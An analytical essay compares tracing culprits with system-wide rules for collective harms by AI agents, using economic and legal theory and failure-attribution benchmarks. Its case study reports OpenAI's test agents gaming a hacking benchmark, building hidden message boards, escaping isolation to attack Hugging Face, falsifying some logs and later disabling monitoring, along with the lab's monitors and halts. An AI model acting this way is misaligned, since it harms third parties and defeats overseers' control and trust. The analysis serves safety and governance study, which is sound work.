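# Changing the Rules or Finding the Culprit When Many AI Agents Cause Harm Together

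## Two responses to harm caused by many agents together

An AI agent is one running copy of an AI model that works on a task, such as searching websites, writing software or buying goods, mostly without a person checking each step. Thousands of agents may share one model. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and is responsible for it. Agents from many operators interact in places such as exchanges, websites, marketplaces and a laboratory's own computers. The platform is whoever sets the rules of such a place.

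A collective harm is one that many agents produce by acting together or at once, and that none of them would have produced alone. For example, a service may crash under requests that are each ordinary, or a group of pricing programs may keep prices high even though the sellers never agreed to do so.

Those in charge can respond by finding the culprits or by setting a system-level rule. Culprit-finding means tracing the harm to particular agents, accounts, models or people and then correcting, removing or punishing them. A system-level rule is a limit, price, halt, entry requirement or change of incentives that applies to every participant, whether or not they caused the harm. Road safety uses both, with police to stop speeding drivers and speed bumps to slow everyone. Most of the theory on when to use each comes from economics, law and the study of accidents, and is decades older than AI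 agents.

### The steps of culprit-finding

Finding the culprit starts with noticing the harm. The individual acts behind a collective harm often look unremarkable, so noticing it requires a measurement and some idea of the normal level.

The next step is tracing, which requires lasting records and a stable name for each agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. Someone accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the agents that probed the nearby routers no longer exist, and no company or user claims the agent that approved the connection.

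Attribution means deciding which agent, and which of its actions, caused the outcome. Lawyers commonly begin with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deploying organisations and users.

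Correcting or punishing the culprit then requires access to the model, control of the account, or an operator who is within reach of a court and has money to pay. The last step, deterrence, requires other operators to learn of the sanction and expect to lose more from it than they would gain from similar conduct.

### The kinds of system-level rule

System-level rules skip most of these steps. The main kinds are:

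- halts, which stop all activity for a time (a circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows activity automatically when a measured threshold is crossed);
- quantity limits, which cap how much each participant may do in a given period;
- prices, which charge for each action, ideally by as much as the action costs other people;
- friction, a small added cost, delay or step that makes an action rarer without forbidding it;
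- entry requirements, such as a deposit, a licence or proof of identity;
- changed payoffs, which alter what participants gain from a given behaviour, for instance by penalising a whole group when its total exceeds a limit.

Prices address what economists call an externality, a cost that an action imposes on others and that the actor does not pay. As an example of changing payoffs, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a prediction market in which AI agents copy the earliest bets and suppress minority views. The platform could delay publishing the overall position, or reward agents for contributing different information, without having to work out which agent began the copying.

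Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested players to a wanted result, sorts such measures into two groups. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a decision rule limits what can happen, and a transfer rule sets payments, rewards and penalties. In their example, an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. On a fixed wage, the miner does as little as possible, and the employer expects a profit of $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 only when the miner finds a rich deposit, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner and the expected profit rises to about $1,433, even though the employer never learns how hard the miner worked. Such rules are attractive when watching each participant is expensive, as it normally is with large numbers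 of agents.

### Ten agents and one service

A small example shows how attribution can fail even with perfect records. Ten agents each send 15 requests to a service that fails when it receives more than 100, so the service fails. Without any one of the agents, the total would have been 135 and the service would still have failed. No agent therefore passes the but-for test, although together they caused the failure. A platform that tried to prevent the failure by removing agents would have to remove four, since removing three leaves 105 requests, and it would have no grounds for choosing which four. Capping each agent at 10 requests would bring the total down to 100 and prevent the failure. The cap would also block fewer requests, 50 instead of the 60 lost by removing four agents.

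The result depends on the agents being alike. If one agent sends 70 requests and the other nine send 5 each, the total is 115. Removing one small sender leaves 110, but removing the large one leaves 45. Only the large sender passes the test, and stopping it solves the problem.

Caps have their own weaknesses. On a quiet day, when one agent needs 15 requests and the rest need 5 each, the total is only 60, but the cap still blocks five harmless requests. Operators can also evade the cap. If each of the ten runs two agents and splits the work into 8 requests and 7, every agent obeys the cap and the total is 150 again. A cap therefore requires a reliable way to count participants, even though it doesn't require identifying a culprit.

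*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns the first version of the example into a general principle, arguing that failures in such systems can't be divided among individual agents and so governance has to target the system. This is too strong. The paper acknowledges that many of the failures it examines spread or amplify a single agent's failure, and in those cases finding that agent is useful.

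Some group effects, however, cannot be found by inspecting individual agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations sometimes came to favour one name heavily, although tests of each agent on its own found no such leaning. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that a collective of safe agents is not automatically safe. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned, meaning free of unwanted goals, before they began to interact. Some of what looks like a pure group effect may therefore come from individual agents.

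### Becker's condition for deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the utility expected from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings a gain Y, the chance of conviction is p and the penalty is worth f in money, the expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

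For someone indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. If the alternative is worth nothing, the offence is worth committing as long as the gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

If an offence gains someone $100 and the fine is $1,000, deterrence needs a chance of being caught above 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is $50 and the offence is profitable, but a fine of more than $2,000 restores deterrence without extra policing. Catching people is expensive. Becker cites spending of about $2,000 per person arrested for major felonies in the United States in 1965. Fines cost society almost nothing beyond their collection, so the cheapest policy for offenders indifferent to risk is to catch few and fine them heavily. Becker also notes that offenders generally appear to react more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which in this framework implies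 that they like risk.

The policy of rare but heavy penalties fails when the penalty has a low ceiling. If the worst a platform can do is close an account, and a new account costs 10 cents, the penalty is 10 cents. An operator who earns $1 from each account before losing it keeps 90 cents even if the platform catches every account, so better detection cannot help. Prison at least prevents further offences while the sentence lasts, but closing an account does so only until the operator opens another. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a false company.

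The platform can solve this problem either by tracing the account to an operator who has more to lose or by requiring a deposit. If the deposit is $3 and is forfeited on closure, the operator loses $3.10 per closed account. Even if the platform catches only half of the offending accounts, the expected penalty is $1.55, more than the $1 gain. Honest operators must pay the deposit too, so it is a system-level rule, and finding the culprit works in this case only because that rule is in place.

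### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The choice between the two responses closely resembles the choice legal scholars study between liability and regulation. Under liability, a victim sues the injurer after the harm, so someone must first have identified the injurer. Regulation sets requirements in advance for everyone who engages in an activity. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine which is better.

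The first factor is who knows more about the risk. If private parties understand their own activities better than the authorities do, liability works better because it lets them choose the precautions. The second is whether injurers can pay, since someone with few assets has little reason to fear a large claim. The third is the chance that injurers escape suit. The second and third factors weaken liability and favour regulation. The fourth is administrative cost, where liability often does better. Shavell (2012) observed in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that authorities ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not any harm has occurred, whereas a negligence case arises only after harm.

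*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a formal version. Each party chooses how much to spend on care. Under liability, it weighs that spending against what it expects to pay, which is the chance of an accident times the chance of a suit times the smaller of the harm and the party's total assets. A regulator who cannot tell the parties apart has to set one standard for all, and the best one suits a party of average risk.

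For example, suppose that an accident does $100 of harm for half the parties and $900 for the other half, and that spending x dollars on care reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). The ideal spending is $9 per party in the first half and $29 in the second. The best uniform standard is about $21, so the first half spends more than twice the ideal amount and the second half spends too little. Care and accidents together then cost an average of about $44 per party. Under liability, if everyone can pay the damages they owe, the average is about $41 when victims sue half the time and $49 when they sue a quarter of the time. The two approaches cost the same when victims sue about 38% of the time.

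Lawsuits tend to work poorly against collective harms. Shavell gives two reasons why an injurer might escape suit, that the harm is hard to trace to its source and that it is widely dispersed, and both may well apply when thousands of agents overload a service. But knowledge of the risk is usually divided, because each operator knows how urgent its own requests are and only the platform sees the total. An extension of the model covers this situation, in which the parties know one part of the risk and only the regulator knows another.

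In the model, it is usually better to use regulation and liability together. Regulation can then be less strict than it would be alone, because the prospect of liability leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the rules require. This advantage disappears if suits are so rare, or assets so small, that liability no longer influences anyone. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, reached a similar result for taxes on harmful activity, finding that liability should apply in full and a tax should make up only for the injurers who would escape suit.

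### Reason's two approaches to error

The economic accounts assume that actors calculate. The psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000) considers people who make mistakes, mainly in hospitals, and compares two approaches to accidents. The person approach attributes an accident to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of the individual at the scene, and responds with discipline, retraining, lawsuits and blame. The system approach treats errors as consequences of working conditions. It expects people to err, and tries to remove the conditions that provoke errors and build defences that catch them.

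In aviation maintenance, which Reason considered similar to medicine, some 90% of quality lapses were found blameless, and the same circumstances tend to produce similar errors whoever is on duty. Reason compared individual unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which keep coming when swatted one at a time, and thought it better to drain the swamp by changing the conditions that produce the errors. He conceded that blame is emotionally satisfying and suits managers, who would rather separate a person's act from the institution's responsibility.

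Blame also makes people afraid to report near misses, and without those reports nobody finds the recurring traps. Something similar may happen with AI, since the people who make and use agents risk liability and, as Arbel and colleagues note, would prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them. However, Reason did not want to abolish blame. For a reporting culture to work, people must agree on which conduct deserves blame, so it is still necessary to find some culprits.

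### What is different about AI agents

AI agents can share a model, so a developer who corrects the model corrects every copy that runs on it, whereas a hospital that retrains one nurse does not change the others. Deleting a single copy may change nothing, because the next copy to receive the same task is likely to behave in the same way. Correcting a model is thus a form of culprit-finding that, like a system-level rule, affects many agents at once. It also has some of the drawbacks of such a rule, since it changes copies that were doing useful work for operators who had no part in the harm. It does not change agents built on a competitor's model.

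Whether punishing one copy deters the others depends on what the copies are trying to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts does not deter Betty. If the twins are content so long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will work. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, with property that a court could seize. That would give the culprit something to lose, as Becker's condition requires. The proposal would also need new law, and it relies on a prediction that AI systems would organise themselves into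 such stable units.

Operators are the more familiar target, but sometimes the fault lies in the task. In July 2026, agents of the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. "The culprit" can therefore be an agent, a model, an operator or a faulty task, and the respective remedies are stopping the agent, retraining the model, fining the operator or rewriting the task. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) recommends locating the source of a behaviour before choosing the intervention. Rules about outputs protect poorly against a fault inside the model, because the fault can persist while the outputs appear compliant.

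### Five measures for comparing cases

Speed is how quickly a response takes effect after a harm starts. It matters more with AI than with people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that guardrails have to be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and humans will often be unable to oversee them in real time.

A response is accurate to the extent that it reaches those who contributed to the harm and spares those who did not. An investigation can both miss contributors and accuse bystanders.

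Losses to innocent participants include refused requests, delays, fees and wrongful bans. These losses do not always make the system safer. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which strict rules lowered the total benefit to participants but left the measured level of harm at 0.300, the same as with no rules. The simulated agents did not adapt their behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about deterrence.

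Ease of evasion is how little effort a participant needs to continue as before by replacing an account, splitting work between agents or staying just inside a limit. In the same simulations, agents that stayed close to the rules' thresholds raised the level of harm to 0.353.

Durability is how long the effect lasts after operators adapt and developers release new models. It takes the longest to establish, and a trial of a few weeks can easily be too short.

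## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face should have been an easy case for finding the culprit. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and managed the computers they ran on. It had the records, and it could stop any agent, retrain any model or change any rule without asking another company.

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another.

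Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents used login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy some private data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

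Most of the discussion on the board was about tasks the agents could not solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

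### The founder of the board and its successor

Some agents mattered far more than others. One, which called itself PHASEONE10841, opened the main board late on July 8 by asking for help with a task it had found impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 also found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and raised the question of credentials on the board, which seems to have started the search that led to the attack.

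About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder handed over its notes, and this successor began dividing work among hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent around 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but even 17% of the 1,200 agents would be a lot for one agent to reach.

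These figures cover all activity on the board, and most of the successor's assignments concerned ways to fool the scorer. The successor was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when the attack escalated and other organisers became more active. A different agent found the credentials and the first way in. Another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's computers, and then directed much of what followed. An investigator looking for a ringleader could make a case against any of these four.

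Most participants did not need a ringleader either. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 mentioned getting at the scorer or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. However, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part, which is hard to attribute to the influence of one or two agents.

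### What happened when agents and messages disappeared

It is doubtful whether the founder passes the but-for test. Another message board had already been active for about five hours when PHASEONE10841, unaware of it, opened its own. Without the founder, the agents would still have had somewhere to meet. The earlier board attracted far fewer of them, though, and might never have grown large enough to support an attack.

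Agents that share a model also tend to have the same ideas. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other, apparently without any contact. Stopping the first agent would have delayed mailboxes by a few hours at most.

OpenAI had already erased an entire message board without intending to. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since May 12, and by July 4 their traffic had brought the service down. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control of it and restricted the requests they could make. It then rebuilt the service, which cleared the messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had a new board that used a method the restrictions did not cover.

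The failure is evidence against both responses. The new restrictions were system-level rules, and agents evaded them in about a day. They were also narrow, closing particular routes but leaving in place a service that all the agents shared. Erasing the messages did not help, because the agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more frequent as training went on. It believes the behaviour grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together using an official tool.

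This makes the model a better candidate for the culprit than any single agent. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. These shares do not show which model's agents were more likely to join, because the shares also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

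But correcting or withdrawing the research model would not have been enough. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this was a distinct model with different later-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.

The fall in activity on July 12 is only weak evidence that removing ringleaders works. Around 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the main organisers had gone, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary participants had gone too, and the attack had so far found nothing useful about the scorer, both of which may also have reduced activity. On July 13 a new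 organiser emerged, and agents again gained administrator access to Artifactory.

### Unsolved tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

If individual agents were largely replaceable, we should examine the conditions they shared. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

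Agents with an unsolved task still didn't always use the board. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of them would have had an unsolved task, several times the number that used the main board. How long an agent could keep working probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI found that participation rose with reasoning effort, meaning the amount of text an agent may generate while working through a problem. Some of these agents had far higher limits than any customer gets. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board and more time to exhaust the legitimate approaches.

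OpenAI had also switched off most of its usual protections because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, it built a new test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. This rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, compared with the plainer instructions it gives to research models.

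This is the strongest evidence that the setting mattered, because it comes from deliberately changing the setting and measuring the result. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that a drop this large can occur, so the typical effect may be smaller. A 100-fold reduction might also leave more risk than it seems to, because if it cut 700 attackers to 7, those 7 could still post what they found for everyone else to use.

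Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One continued, pointing to the other agents' behavior with the explanation "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six. None of them alerted one, and some noted that they had no way to reach anyone. A channel for reporting problems would be easy to add, but it would help only if models were also trained to use it.

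### The cost and limits of tracing

For the independent investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They also used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, to run AI models. That comes to about $570 for each agent that joined the attack, excluding working time and the cost of OpenAI's own, larger investigation.

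The investigators spent most of their money on reading transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also caught it making ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

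The results depended heavily on complete records. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. At that stage the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. With the fuller set, they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that probably wrote them, and in 93 cases they found the exact action. An outsider could not have traced nearly as many messages without OpenAI's cooperation.

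The records were good but incomplete. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Some agents had also communicated through other channels. Even when investigators know who wrote a message, they may not know what difference it made. They might find out by rerunning events without a particular agent, but OpenAI had by then quarantined the main model from its own researchers as well as from outsiders, which made the model safer but harder to study.

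OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents too late to stop it. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the outage of July 5 did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until July 20.

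The lockout worked a week before OpenAI knew who was responsible, because defenders can revoke stolen credentials and close off access without identifying the attacker. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It based that estimate on a test using an incident it had already studied closely, and a monitor may do worse on a new kind of attack. The June alert also shows that detection helps little if nobody has decided in advance what should trigger a halt.

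### Remedies for the model and for the system

OpenAI used both responses. To deal with the model, it shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23 and restricted access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped training and running models derived from the research model. Staff found and shut down another version on July 29, which shows how easy it was to miss a copy even inside one company. Few people had been using the model, so withdrawing it did relatively little harm to the innocent.

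OpenAI has also changed how it trains later models. Its earlier training had unintentionally rewarded agents for some successful cheating. It is now expanding the use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for pointing out a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Other exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their original task when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers. This training corrects the culprit by changing its payoffs, much as a platform might change payoffs for all its participants.

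OpenAI began changing the system on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied outgoing network access to every workload in the affected research environment, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It has since been building stronger isolation between workloads and tighter limits on what they can reach over the network. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

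Under another new rule, for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like a circuit breaker, the rule allows a halt before anyone has proved which agent is at fault. It might well have stopped the June 27 run if the alert had been rated severe enough.

These measures disrupted the work of people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. The network restrictions also affected projects unrelated to hacking tests. A company can impose such losses on itself fairly quickly, but a marketplace or website that did the same would impose them on its customers.

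It is too early to tell how long the remedies will last, but there is already one bad sign. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off the monitor, the halts that depend on its alerts will not happen.

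### Who is liable for the agents

That disclosure appears in a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law, meaning that its conduct endangers the public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

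California's complaint against OpenAI covers more than the attack. Bonta's office says OpenAI officials told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, and says its response to subpoenas included "just a smattering of publicly available information". Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition demanding more openness from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

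OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. He also said the company would work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

This reply is a reasonable argument for rules that bind every lab, because a court order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to carry on as before. It is a weaker defence against the charge of carelessness, because a lab can be expected to prepare for a problem that every lab has identified. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the warnings in May and June support him. However, OpenAI had tested its isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws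 that even the software's maker had not known about.

None of these claims depends on which agent did what, so the laborious work of tracing messages matters little to the case. Bonta has to show what the company did and failed to do. The order he seeks would also apply to OpenAI's practices in general. Treating the company as the culprit would lead to new rules for all its agents, including the ones that refused to join the attack.

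Giving up profits would be a weak deterrent by itself. Becker's reasoning implies that a penalty which only takes back the gain leaves an offence profitable unless detection is certain. A company that expected to be caught half the time would still keep half the profit on average. The court order may therefore matter more than the loss of profits.

Criminal law has a more basic gap. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking a website is an offence only if a person does it knowingly. No one at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack while it was happening. Some agents recorded in their reasoning that they had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems, but an agent cannot stand trial. Civil claims avoid much of this difficulty because they can rest on what a company should have foreseen.

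Legislators could narrow the gap by treating an agent's recorded reasoning as something its developer knows, but developers would then have a motive to record less of it or to keep outsiders away. Wijk and colleagues admit that a similar concern, the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators, influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting their report, though they stand by its conclusions. Bonta's suit draws partly on OpenAI's own publications, so other labs may conclude that what they publish can be used against them in court. But if the allegations about the subpoenas are true, the state was not getting what it needed from voluntary openness anyway.

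OpenAI is nevertheless a good target for liability by Shavell's criteria, because it is easy to identify, has money and knows far more about its agents than any regulator does. The case for liability would be much less clear if the 700 agents had been working for 700 customers. Each customer could say that its agent made no difference, and the developer could say that the customers had chosen the tasks and switched off the safeguards. In the July attack, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so California does not have to decide how to divide the blame between them.

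## Tests of whether the responsible agent can be found

Tracing the July attack took three investigators, OpenAI's cooperation and about $400,000 of computing. Researchers are trying to automate this kind of work on a much smaller scale. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the log of a task that a team of AI agents failed, then names the agent at fault and the step (the turn in the log) where that agent went wrong.

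This is about the easiest setting for finding the culprit, because the teams have only a few agents, one developer controls all of them, and the agents have no motive to hide what they did. A method that fails here is unlikely to work in a marketplace with thousands of agents and many owners.

### How annotators label the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this research with a collection of logs called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, in which teams of up to five agents tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from one hand-built team and have up to 130 steps.

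The goal is to find the decisive error in a failed task, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Correcting a mistake here means changing one agent's action at one step, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the later steps adjust. This is the but-for test applied to a single step. For example, if a browsing agent copies the wrong figure from a web page and another agent adds it to a total, the copying is the decisive error and the wrong total is a consequence.

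Three experts annotated the logs by reading them and judging what a correction would have done, without rerunning the tasks. This took them 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The guidelines required them to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several had erred, and to choose one even if none had made an obvious mistake, so they could not answer that no particular agent was at fault.

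### How far accuracy has risen

Zhang and colleagues tested three simple methods, mainly with GPT-4o. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guesses. Showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% for random guesses. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

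The agent score is also less strict than the step score. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent, because the same agent may act many times.

Scores rose considerably in 2026, partly because of fuller logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failures, then hid parts of the record to test how much they mattered. With the same method and model, the full record raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. Letting the program rerun part of the task to check its tentative answers added three more percentage points for the step and less than one for the agent.

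Better methods also improved results on the old logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces the failure backwards. The model also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then lists at most four candidates and judges which correction would have made the task succeed. Using GPT-4o, this method found the step at fault in 50.0% of the logs from algorithm-assembled teams and 32.8% of those from the hand-built team. The best of the original methods found it in 17.8% and 6.9% under the same conditions.

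| Test | Correct answer to the task supplied | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | in half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | yes | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, algorithm-assembled teams | no | 66.7% | 50.0% |
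| Liao and colleagues, hand-built team | no | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Stronger models explain less of the rise in accuracy. Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, and all did worse, perhaps because the method had been tuned to GPT-4o. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DCFA* that GPT-5 located only 15.9% and 3.5% of the steps in the two sets when it read the whole log, but 47.6% and 24.1% with their causal method. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so current accuracy may be higher.

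The reported gains from new methods are open to some doubt. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four other published methods and could not match the reported scores. The method of Liao and colleagues includes rules for deciding, for instance, whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may partly lead the program to copy the annotators' habits.

Methods described as "causal" often only have a model imagine the correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a claim about the cause should normally rest on repeated reruns from a frozen point with the suspected cause removed or replaced. Some methods do rerun the task. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo a step and measures how the chance of failure changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several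 replacements for a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement makes the task succeed. Several steps can pass this test, and a step can pass because of a single lucky replacement.

Researchers are also moving away from the idea that each failure has a single correct culprit. According to *DeFA* (2026), some logs in Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, have several acceptable answers. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any diagnosis that leads to an effective fix, whether or not it identifies the earliest cause. That standard is sensible for repair, but meeting it does not establish who was to blame.

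### Ten agents and no decisive error

These scores all rest on the assumption that there is a decisive error to find. In the earlier example, ten agents each send 15 requests to a service that can handle 100. No single agent's error is decisive, because correcting any one agent still leaves 135 requests. Under the Who&When guidelines, an annotator would still have to name one of the ten.

When several errors contribute to a failure, Wang and colleagues choose the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, a coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and a third agent made up an answer. Correcting either of the first two mistakes would have helped without solving the problem, so they chose the third. This method works when the mistakes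 differ in importance, but it could not single out one of ten identical agents.

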